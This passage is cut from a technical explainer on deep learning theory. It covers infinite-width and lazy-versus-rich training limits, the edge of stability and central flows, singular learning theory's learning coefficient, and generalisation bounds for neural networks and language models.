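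3. If the weights hardly move, few neurons start or stop responding to any example, so H hardly changes and its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

Each statement relies on another, and a large enough width makes them all hold together. The width that the proof requires grows as

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)

For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, n⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The other factors make the number larger, because λ₀ is at most 0.5 for inputs of length 1 and δ is below 1. The formula omits a constant, so it does not give an exact requirement. For comparison, the K2 Team's largest language model has about 3.8 × 10¹¹ weights in total.

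Du and colleagues used the simplest available inequalities and expected others to reduce the required width. They cite an earlier result which implies that, when the number of neurons times the number of inputs is at least n, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero training error. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs per image, so 17 neurons would meet this condition. However, the result does not show that gradient descent reaches such a minimum, so it does not lower the width of 10²⁸ that their own proof requires.

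Du and colleagues ran experiments on 1,000 random inputs with random labels. Wider networks converged faster and their weights moved less, as the proof suggests. But even for this dataset, a width of n⁶ would mean 10¹⁸ hidden units, too many for any computer to train, so the experiments used much narrower networks that the proof does not cover. The results give some support to the proof's conclusion, but leave open whether the proof correctly explains it.

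The assumption about the data seems much milder, since it requires only that no two inputs be parallel. Most real datasets satisfy it, but the required width grows rapidly as two inputs get close to parallel. For two inputs of length 1 at right angles, λ₀ is 0.5. If they are one degree apart, λ₀ is about 0.0029, and the required width is about 900 million times larger. The proof also holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, so it cannot explain why a trained network classifies new images correctly.

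### Letting the features move

The right-hand column of the earlier table shows rich training, in which the weights move substantially at every width. When theorists let the width of such a network go to infinity, they can no longer use a fixed kernel, so they track how the distribution of weights across all the neurons changes during training. This calculation is harder, but it can describe groups of neurons that specialise in different features. μP extends the scaling for rich training to networks with many layers.

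*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that multiplying a model's output by a large factor α can make training lazy, just as large width can. This works for almost any model whose output starts near zero. To raise the scaled output by 3, the unscaled output only has to rise by 3/α, so the weights can stay close to where they started.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons is trained to imitate a network of three. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and line up with those of the smaller network. With α = 30, the loss falls but the weights hardly move. The two runs have the same architecture and width, so a researcher cannot tell from a network's size alone which theory applies. They can check directly by measuring how far the weights or the hidden activity moved.

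Finite networks match each limit better for some quantities than for others. Jacot and colleagues compared wide networks with the lazy limit on points around a circle and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found similar behaviour. Kernel theory also predicts the test error of linearised networks accurately. But Simon and colleagues note that kernel theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs, because a real network can learn new features. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear, which is plausible because pretraining has already built the features and fine-tuning may only need to recombine them.

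The strongest evidence for the rich limit is that, with μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant across sufficiently wide networks. The limit does not fully explain this success, because the theory lets width grow without bound, while practical networks have widths far smaller than their number of training examples. Simon and colleagues point to research suggesting that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

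These checks show agreement on particular quantities, but they do not give a general error estimate for a network of a given width. The table of kernel growth gives such an estimate for the toy network, and a developer would need a similar one for a transformer.

### Assumptions about the data

Much of the theory assumes that every input is a list of independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. The inputs then contain no patterns, so the only structure in the data is the rule that generates the correct outputs. The assumption is easy to check, and it is false for photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

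Theorists usually also choose a simple rule relating inputs to outputs. In a single-index model, for example, the output depends on the input only through one weighted sum, v · x. Suppose there are 150 inputs and the correct output is (v · x)³. A method with fixed, general-purpose features may have to learn a coefficient for each of the 573,800 products of three inputs, while a network that can find the direction v has to learn only 150 numbers. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have proved that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods in such settings.

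This advantage depends on the target having a simple structure that the network can find. If the 573,800 coefficients were unrelated, there would be no single direction to find. The assumption about the target is harder to check than the one about the inputs, because nobody knows the rule that turns a photograph into the label "cat".

A model with fixed features can still help separate general effects from the details of one architecture. Europa Press describes work by Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan at Harvard on ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. With very many variables, random fluctuations in the data combine into a small number of effective parameters, and the physicists show that these fluctuations can stabilise learning. Pehlevan suggests that the same mechanism may help large neural networks avoid overfitting. His suggestion is most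 credible for lazy networks trained with squared error, because they behave like ridge regression, but ridge regression cannot show what happens when features change.

### A nonlinear network with as many examples as weights

Until recently, exact theories of nonlinear networks applied only to those with very few neurons, frozen features or a special activation function. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) drop these restrictions for a network with one hidden layer. They let the width grow in proportion to the input dimension d and the number of examples in proportion to d², so the number of examples stays comparable to the number of weights. They argue that this resembles large language models, whose developers increase weights and training tokens together.

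In exchange, they make strong assumptions about the data. A "teacher" network with random weights generates the correct outputs, and the main theory assumes normally distributed inputs. The "student" network has the same architecture and is given the distributions of the teacher's weights and output noise, but not the weights themselves. It learns by Bayesian inference, which makes optimal use of the examples, so the theory gives the lowest average error that any method could achieve on this task.

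Below a critical number of examples, the best student learns the closest approximation to the teacher that uses only single inputs and products of two inputs. It does not identify the teacher's individual neurons, and its error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. Above that number, the student's neurons begin to align with individual neurons in the teacher, starting with those that affect the output most. In networks with more layers, this alignment begins in the layers nearest the input and spreads towards the output as the number of examples grows, so deeper teachers require more examples.

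Barbier and colleagues tested the theory on a student network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, which has 11,325 weights. They compared it with a model that had 33,750 fixed random features and trained only the final layer. The best student had a lower error than this larger model, which shows that fixing the features can increase error. However, they found the best student by starting the search close to the teacher's weights, an advantage that ordinary training does not have.

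For some teachers, practical algorithms failed to reach the specialised solution, particularly when the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values. Barbier and colleagues argue that, for many targets, the time to specialise grows as e^(cd), where d is the number of inputs and c is a constant below 1. If c were 0.1, doubling the number of inputs from 150 to 300 would multiply that time by about 3.3 million. Their equations also have solutions that describe the errors at which several algorithms get stuck, and the one for Adam is fairly accurate.

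The theory does well on the first two tests. It produces precise curves, and researchers can test its central assumption experimentally, namely that the outputs of trained networks jointly follow a bell curve. However, it relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not a full proof. An extended version of the theory also predicted performance when the inputs were MNIST images, which is some evidence on the third test. That result does not show what happens when the correct outputs come from human judgement instead of a teacher network.

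Extra layers bring back restrictions on the activation function. With two hidden layers, the function's quadratic part must be zero, which allows tanh. With three or more, its linear part must also be zero, which excludes the standard choices. Barbier and colleagues say these restrictions are practical, because the number of quantities to track grows very quickly with depth.

Barbier and colleagues state that their theory covers what trained networks can do but not how learning proceeds during training. It identifies which solution is best for a given number of examples, but a theory of training must also predict which solution gradient descent will find. The Italian news site In Terris, which reports that *Physical Review X* published the study, describes it too broadly as revealing how AI learns from data.

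### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

Simon and colleagues say that many theorists see most practical neural networks as noisy, finite approximations to a network of infinite size. They call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a network like a simulation of airflow that divides space into a grid, where a finer grid gives a smaller error. If it is true, limiting width and depth would usually make performance worse, but would save data, memory and computation. The same idea may apply to the learning rate and the batch size.

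The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Suppose researchers train networks of many widths, tune each one carefully, and find that a moderate width gives the lowest test loss. The hypothesis could still be true if another change, such as stronger weight decay or earlier stopping, let the widest networks do equally well, so the researchers would have to look for one.

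This happened with batch noise when Geiping and colleagues roughly matched its benefit in full-batch training. Supporters of the hypothesis can count this as evidence, but sceptics can reply that the hypothesis is too hard to refute because someone can always propose another substitute.

It is also unclear which infinite network a finite one approximates. A finite network that outperforms the lazy limit does not refute the hypothesis, because the rich limit might perform as well. As depth grows, dividing each layer's output by the number of layers leads to a different infinite limit than dividing it by the square root of that number. Simon and colleagues report that transformers scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions.

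The amount of data matters as well. If the width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit every example, and the theory does not capture how loss depends on model size in scaling laws. Barbier and colleagues take a different limit, in which the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

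Differences between random seeds are harder to explain when they affect behaviour outside the training data. In the rich limit, every run starts with the same distribution of neurons and an output of zero, so with the same data and very small steps, the theory predicts that every run learns the same function. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some six-layer transformers learned the correct English rule and others learned the word-order rule. If the hypothesis covers this behaviour, the split should disappear as the networks get wider. Researchers could test this by training many seeds at several widths and counting how many runs learn each rule.

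## Simplifying assumptions about the optimiser

A theory can also simplify how the weights move. Saxe and colleagues' solution for linear networks treats training as smooth motion, as if the steps were vanishingly small. Barbier and colleagues replace training with Bayesian inference, which omits the motion. A real optimiser takes large steps along a single path, so both simplifications have to be tested against real training runs.

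### Infinitely small steps

As the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows to compensate, gradient descent becomes gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Time t is the learning rate η multiplied by the number of steps. Suppose the loss is ½Sx², which has curvature S everywhere. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, while gradient flow multiplies it by e^(−ηS) over the same time. The stability limit given earlier follows because 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1 only if S is below 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1.

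| Curvature | Gradient descent, one step | Gradient flow, same time | Gradient descent after 50 steps from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.90 | × 0.905 | 0.005 |
| 19 | × −0.90 | × 0.150 | 0.005 |
| 21 | × −1.10 | × 0.122 | 117 |

Gradient flow converges for every positive curvature, so a theory that uses it cannot say when training will become unstable.

Classical proofs about gradient descent assume that the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ. By the descent lemma, each step then lowers the loss by at least η(2 − ηℓ)/2 times the squared length of the gradient, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, that factor is 0.005 when ℓ = 19 but −0.005 when ℓ = 21, so at ℓ = 21 the lemma no longer rules out an increase in the loss.

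### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested this assumption by tracking the sharpness of networks during training. They computed every gradient on the full dataset, so there was no batch noise. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 2/600, its sharpness rose through almost the whole run but never reached the limit of 600.

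At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then started swinging back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and each swing was larger than the last. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. It then started falling again, with frequent small rises, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. On a quadratic loss, the weights would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

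They found the same behaviour in many fully connected and convolutional networks, in three standard image classifiers and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Two further experiments tested whether the limit controls the sharpness. In the first, they added momentum, which changes the limit on a quadratic loss to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the momentum setting. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit is 380 instead of 200, and the sharpness rose to the new limit and levelled off there. In the second, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, and the sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit of 300.

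A very small learning rate would stay below the limit but make training extremely slow. For one image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under a close numerical approximation to gradient flow. Gradient descent would therefore need a learning rate below 0.0009 to remain stable throughout, and at least 16,622 steps to finish. At a learning rate of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. The descent lemma therefore does not cover the learning rates people would normally choose for this network.

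Gradient flow is often a good approximation below the limit. Gradient descent followed it closely in many of the networks, including the three standard classifiers, but not in the transformer or in a deep linear network. The close agreement is unexplained, because the proven bounds on the distance between the two paths grow exponentially with time.

No one fully understands why the sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. The lazy limit doesn't explain the rise, because the Hessian hardly changes in a very wide lazy network.

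### How oscillations reduce the sharpness

The two-weight network with loss (ab − 3)² shows how gradient descent can escape a region that is too sharp. Suppose training starts at a = 3 and b = 1.01. Gradient flow would end very close to a = 3 and b = 1, where the loss is too sharp for gradient descent to be stable at a learning rate of 0.12.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²r², where r = ab − 3 is the error. This factor is almost exactly 1 while the error is small. As the weights oscillate, the error grows, and the loss climbs from 0.0009 to about 2.5 after 13 steps. By then, each step makes the two weights noticeably more equal, which lowers the sharpness of the nearest solution. The oscillations soon die away, and training converges to about a = 2.37 and b = 1.27, where the sharpness is 14.4.

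In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed that the same mechanism operates for a large class of losses. A quadratic approximation of the loss misses it because the curvature of a quadratic never changes, so they included the cubic term. When the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction, this term adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness S. Each step of gradient descent therefore also moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the oscillation.

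Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each step changes x and y as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the rate at which following the loss gradient raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. (This β is not the momentum coefficient.) While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once y is positive, x grows with every step. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle repeats.

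Suppose η = 0.01, α = 1 and β = 200, and x starts at 0.01 when the sharpness is exactly 200. Over the first cycle, the sharpness moves between about 198 and 202, and the size of the oscillation moves between 0.01 and 0.25. If x starts at 0.001, the sharpness swings about 2.9 on either side of 200 instead of 1.9.

Damian and colleagues assume that only one direction has reached the limit. Often several have, and the oscillations along them then interact in complicated and often chaotic ways. The theory also takes α as given, so it explains why the sharpness stops rising but not why it rises.

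### A smooth path through the oscillations

In the example with α = 1 and β = 200, the starting value of x changes the size of the cycle but not the average of x². If the sharpness returns to the same value at the end of each cycle, its average change is zero, so the average of x² must be 2α/β, or 0.01.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, built a theory on such averages. They replace the oscillating path with a smooth one, the central flow. When one direction has reached the limit, it is

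dθ/dt = −[∇L + ½σ²∇S], with σ² = 2α/β

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. (They include η in the equation so that one unit of time is one step.) Below the limit, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. At the limit, the extra term cancels exactly the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness. When several directions reach the limit, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and three conditions determine it: no curvature may exceed 2/η, the weights may oscillate only in directions that have reached the limit, and the matrix must be a possible covariance matrix.

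The central flow separates two effects of the learning rate. Doubling η from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the speed of training, but it also lowers the highest allowed sharpness from 200 to 100, which can send the weights along a different path. The theory also explains how training makes progress even though the loss repeatedly jumps up. The loss never rises along the central flow, but the measured loss is higher on average by σ²/η, which is 0.01/0.01 = 1 in the example, because the weights are usually on the sides of a valley rather than at the bottom.

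Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with real training. In one test, they trained a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on part of CIFAR-10. Its sharpness reached the limit after about 2,900 steps, and a second direction reached it after about 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow but kept moving further from gradient flow. The theory also predicted the variance of the oscillations in each direction, even when three directions oscillated at once. These results are much stronger evidence than a matching loss curve, because very different weights can give the same loss. The agreement was similar for other architectures.

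The derivation is not a proof, because it takes the fact that the sharpness stops at 2/η from experiment and then calculates the oscillation needed to hold it there. The central flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate, and on some problems small errors in the predicted oscillations add up over a long run. These last two problems seem to be more common with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, than with squared error.

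The central flow also gives a different kind of prediction from a scaling law. To follow it, a researcher needs the real network and data, and has to compute the sharpest directions along the way. The theory is useful for working out how changing the learning rate affects the path of training, but following the flow takes more compute than running gradient descent.

### Training on small batches

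When Cohen and colleagues trained on small batches instead of the full dataset in 2021, the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value, and nobody could calculate its value from the hyperparameters. Smaller batches generally kept the sharpness lower.

A calculation with one weight suggests why. Suppose every batch has its lowest loss at x = 0, but the curvature varies from batch to batch, with mean m and variance v. A step multiplies x² by (1 − ηS)², where S is that batch's curvature. On average, x² shrinks only if

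m + v/m < 2/η

With η = 0.1, the right-hand side is 20. If the mean curvature is 15 and its standard deviation is 10, the left-hand side is 21.7, so training is unstable even though the mean is well below 20. Batches four times as large would cut the variance from 100 to 25 and the left-hand side to 16.7, making training stable. But in a real network, the location of the minimum also varies between batches, and many directions interact. Researchers have proposed similar stability conditions for real networks, but Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that minibatch training stays at the resulting limit the way full-batch training stays at its own.

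The stochastic differential equation described earlier, in which noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, cannot be accurate for every combination of the two. As batches grow, its noise disappears and it turns into gradient flow, which is known to fail at the edge of stability. Theorists have calculated the average path of training with batch noise, but only in special cases, such as when the learning rate is close to zero and the network already fits its data.

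Cohen and colleagues derived central flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, on full batches, but they leave a central flow for small batches as an open question. The RMSProp flows show that the optimiser adjusts its steps to the local curvature and that its oscillations also steer it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still listed a full extension to stochastic and adaptive optimisers as a goal. Central flows, the best-tested description of how weights move, therefore do not yet apply to AdamW on small batches, which is how developers train most language models.

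### Replacing training with Bayesian inference

Singular learning theory uses a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of following the path of the weights. It starts with a prior distribution and updates it with the data to get the posterior. After n independent examples, the posterior probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss. The theory studies which regions of weights hold most of the posterior probability.

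A region of weight settings can hold a lot of probability because its loss is low or because many of its settings have nearly the lowest loss in the region. The learning coefficient λ measures the second property. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at setting w exceeds the region's lowest loss. As ε shrinks, the share of settings with K below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means more settings are nearly as good as the best one. The table assumes that each weight is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.

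| Excess loss K | λ | Share of weights with K below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 10% |
| a² + b² | 1 | 0.008% |
| (ab)² | 1/2 | 5.6% |

The last two rows both have two weights. Both weights have to be close to zero in the third row, but only one has to be in the fourth.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives the general definition of λ. A theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) and so on. This change also stretches volume by a factor that includes uⱼ^(hⱼ) for each coordinate. λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

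If the best setting is unique and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ, because many directions around a trained solution have almost no curvature. Theorists have worked out λ for some models, including deep linear networks.

The factor e^(−nK) is negligible unless K is around 1/n or less. The share of weights that satisfy this is about n^(−λ), so the total for a region is about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm, called the free energy, is the formula used earlier to compare regions:

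F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, and the region with the lowest F dominates.

### When the simpler solution loses

Suppose a simpler solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a more accurate one, but its λ is lower by 5. The two have equal free energy when 0.001n = 5 log n, or

n/log n = 5,000

which gives n ≈ 54,500. With 10,000 examples, the simpler solution is favoured by a factor of about e³⁶. Close to the switch, the preference changes quickly: 5,000 examples beyond it, the more accurate solution is already favoured by about 90 to 1. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could move the switch by several thousand examples.

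Watanabe notes that the solution with the most posterior probability is not always the one that predicts best. The average error on a new example equals the increase in free energy from adding that example, apart from a constant that is the same for every solution, so it is about L + λ/n. By this measure, the more accurate solution becomes better above 5,000 examples, where 0.001 exceeds 5/n. Between 5,000 and 54,500 examples, Bayesian learning mostly chooses the simpler solution even though the other would predict better.

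At the scale of a language model, only huge differences in λ can outweigh differences in loss. The K2 Team's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. If each token counted as an independent example, a solution with a loss 0.001 higher would need a λ about 500 million lower to be preferred. That is possible in principle, because λ could be as high as 190 billion in a model with 379 billion weights. But the tokens in a document are far from independent, so the right value of n is unclear.

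### Measuring λ and finding stages in training

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, but it can be estimated by sampling. Watanabe showed that the free energy is close to the average total loss over a posterior flattened by multiplying the loss in the exponent by 1/log n. Subtracting the total loss at the trained weights from this average and dividing by log n gives an estimate of λ. For example, if there are 10,000 examples and the loss per example is 2.000 at the trained weights and averages 2.046 over the samples, the total difference is 460 and log n is 9.21, so λ is about 50. The samples have to stay near the trained weights, or the estimate will describe some other solution.

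Researchers use such estimates to look for stages in training when a network moves from a simple solution to a more complex one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies of small language models that first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer sequences, and then more complex structures such as induction and matching nested brackets.

The study of small transformers by Carroll and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tests more directly the order of solutions that the free energy formula predicts. The networks had to infer a linear relationship from examples in their context. They first approached a simpler solution that generalised, which had the lower estimated λ, and then settled on one that memorised. The safety argument built on the theory concerns the opposite case, in which the simpler solution is a harmful shortcut.

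Gradient flow also produces stages, so they are not strong evidence for the Bayesian account. In Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, strong patterns appear before weak ones without any posterior. The two accounts differ in timing. From the small starting value used earlier, gradient flow takes about three times as long to half-learn a pattern of strength 1 as one of strength 4. In the Bayesian account, leaving a pattern unlearned adds loss proportional to its strength squared. If both patterns add equally to λ, n/log n must therefore be 16 times larger for the posterior to favour learning the weaker pattern than the stronger one.

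Comparing these numbers would require a rule for converting training steps into examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a hypothesis that training at step t resembles the posterior for some n that grows with t, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how fast. If any increasing rule is allowed, only the order of the stages can be tested. Changing the scale of the starting weights could also separate the accounts, because it changes the timing under gradient flow but doesn't affect the posterior if the prior stays the same.

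### Gradient descent does not sample from a posterior

The main objection to singular learning theory is that an optimiser does not choose weights according to their posterior probability. It follows the gradient from its starting point and can get stuck, as the two-weight network does at a = b = 0. After ten examples, the factor e^(−nL) at that point is e⁻⁹⁰, so the posterior puts almost no probability there. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that gradient descent need not find the most probable weights.

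Sometimes the difference doesn't matter. In a network that is linear in its weights, such as the one that classified objects by shape and colour, training leaves whatever the data do not determine at its random starting value. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with the same variance for each weight, the results of many runs follow exactly the posterior for an exact fit, with the starting distribution as the prior. This suggests the Bayesian account is most reliable for lazy networks.

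Treating training as sampling from the posterior becomes less accurate once two weights multiply each other. Suppose a and b start from normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and training makes ab equal 3. Gradient flow preserves a² − b², so its standard deviation across many runs stays at 2. Under the posterior for an exact fit, it is about 3.7. Gradient descent with a large learning rate gives results even further from the posterior, because its oscillations make the two weights more equal.

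One defence of the theory is that adding noise brings gradient descent closer to Bayesian inference. Watanabe notes that gradient descent with random noise is the same as the Langevin equation, which physicists use for particles jostled by heat. With the right kind of noise and enough time, the weights would visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But the noise from small batches varies in strength with direction and position, and real runs may end long before the weights have crossed from one valley of the loss to another.

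A better defence is that some of the theory's forecasts have succeeded. Wang and Murfet used the theory to choose training data that changed which rule small transformers learned, although part of their reasoning was wrong. This supports using λ as a guide to what training will favour, at least in small networks, but it does not show that the free energy formula is numerically accurate for gradient descent.

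Even if training were exactly Bayesian, the theory wouldn't explain why the functions that real architectures favour so often suit real data. That explanation has to come from the architecture and the data themselves. λ depends on how an architecture turns weights into functions. In an architecture that ignored its input for almost every setting of the weights, constant functions would have a very low λ. Bayesian learning would then prefer constant functions until the data were overwhelming, as the theory correctly describes.

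## Guarantees about error on new data of the same kind

Some theorems limit how often a trained network errs without describing how its weights moved. Statisticians call them generalisation bounds. They relate the training error, the share of the n training examples that the network gets wrong, to the true error, the share it would get wrong among all the inputs the same source could supply. Anyone can count the training error, but the true error is unknown. A typical bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has the form

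true error ≤ training error + gap

The δ allows for an unlucky draw of training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that such a guarantee applies only to the loss and the distribution the examples were drawn from, so it does not cover distribution shift.

### A bound from the length of a description

If someone picks a function before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the function's true error exceeds its error on n examples by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). For 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.05, ε is 0.012. This is why held-out test sets work. If a network gets 5% of 10,000 unseen images wrong, its true error is at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence.

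The same calculation fails for the training examples, because training selected the network for doing well on them. Part of the network's score on those examples may be due to luck, as with the best of the 20 useless changes to training described earlier.

The remedy is to allow for every function training might have selected. Before seeing the data, we choose a code that gives each function h a binary description, where no description is the beginning of another. We define P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of h's description in bits. These values sum to at most 1 over all functions.

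1. Allow each function a failure probability of δP(h), so that simple functions get larger shares.
2. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solve for ε, which gives ε = √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/(2n)).
3. Add up the failure probabilities. The total is at most δ, so the bound holds for all functions at once, including the one that training selects.

The term ln 1/P(h) is the description length in nats, which is 0.693 times the number of bits. When δ is 0.05, ln 1/δ is only 3, so for most networks the gap is roughly

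√(description length in nats / 2n)

The table gives this gap for 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10.

| Description of the network | Length in nats | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A million 32-bit weights | 22.2 million | 14.9 |
| 18,000 bytes | 99,800 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 bytes | 5,545 | 0.24 |
| 14 bits | 9.7 | 0.01 |

A gap of 14.9 means that the true error is at most 1,490 percentage points above the training error. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to rule anything out. If the network compresses to 1,000 bytes and has a training error of 5%, its true error is at most about 29%. A gap of one percentage point would require a description of about 14 bits, which can distinguish only 16,384 functions. Bounds of this kind are therefore rarely close to the measured gaps.

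The bound is tighter if the network makes no training errors. A function with true error ε gets all n training examples right with probability at most e^(−nε), so the bound on the gap becomes the description length divided by n, without the square root. For a 1,000-byte description, the bound falls from 0.24 to 0.11.

The bound holds for any code fixed in advance. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains that a code poorly suited to the network makes the bound loose but not false.

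### Why the classical bounds failed

Older bounds depend on the size of the whole class of functions that a network can represent. The best-known one measures this size by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The gap between training error and error on new data is at most a constant times √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples.

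In 2017, Zhang and co-authors showed that neural networks can fit training sets with random labels. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that a network this flexible also has weight settings that fit the correct training labels but get new inputs wrong. A bound that assigns the same gap between training and test error to every function in the class has to cover those settings too, so it is useless for the settings that do well on new inputs. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, the VC bound is already the best of its type up to a constant factor, so a cleverer proof would not help.

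Theorists then hoped to count only the functions that gradient descent finds. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that even this may fail if the bound relies on uniform convergence, which requires training error and true error to be close for every function in a set at once. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1, and the learned function labels everything correctly except that, for each training input x, it mislabels −x. A new input will almost certainly not be one of these mislabelled points, so the true error is zero. But a training set with the sign of every input reversed was just as likely to occur, and the function learned from it gets every example in the original set wrong. A uniform bound has to cover that function as well, so it must allow a gap of 100% between training error and true error, even though the learning rule generalises perfectly.

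Nagarajan and Kolter proved their result for particular artificial data distributions, and Valle-Pérez and Louis list several ways around it. Natural data may be more favourable. A bound can also use the training examples directly, or cover a simpler function and then limit how much the network differs from it. It can also ignore harmless gaps in which the training error is higher than the true error, as in the toy example. The result therefore rules out one method of proof but does not show that every bound must fail.

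### Describing a region of weights

PAC-Bayes (PAC for "probably approximately correct") bounds reduce description length by specifying a distribution Q over weights instead of one exact setting. If P is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, the description length becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. The bound then limits the average error of networks drawn from Q, apart from a small extra term.

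Suppose P makes each weight equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network still works when each weight varies within an interval of width 0.1. Specifying each weight then takes ln(2/0.1), or about 3 nats, compared with 22 for a 32-bit number. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the gap is still 5.5. To bring it below 1, the average must be under 0.1 nats per weight, so a typical weight must be able to vary over 90% of its range.

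In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for heavily overparameterised networks. Their bounds apply to networks whose weights are random draws from a distribution. Later researchers obtained tighter bounds for image classifiers by severely compressing the classifiers, which usually meant training them differently.

Valle-Pérez and Louis chose Q differently. They used the share p of random weight settings that would give every training example its correct label. The description length is then ln(1/p), and the bound on the error is roughly ln(1/p)/n. If one random network in e^5,000 fitted all 50,000 labels, the true error would be at most about 10%. Zhang and Louis later recommended this quantity in place of measures such as the path norm.

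### Bounds for language models

Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with a limited range, but a language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and their co-authors solved this by mixing each prediction with a uniform guess:

new probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, no token can have a loss above 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

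Tokens in the same document also depend on one another, so the team treated each document as one example. Its dataset had over 9 billion tokens but far fewer documents, so a useful guarantee required a very short description of the trained model. The team randomly initialized a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, then trained a much smaller list of numbers that determined the changes to those weights. The description needed to include only this list, a few settings and the random seed.

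The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. But compression raised the model's loss on held-back text to 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The normal model's bound was 70.76, which is worse than random guessing, so the only informative guarantee was for a model too poor for practical use.

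*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an example. It uses the difference between each token's actual loss and its expected loss given the preceding text. Given everything earlier, these differences average zero, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality holds even though the tokens are dependent. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the team could use models with much longer descriptions. They used released LLaMA2 models after rounding the weights to two bits each.

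| Model | √(nats/2n) at two bits per weight | Bound in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 0.06 | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 0.09 | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 0.20 | 6.39 |
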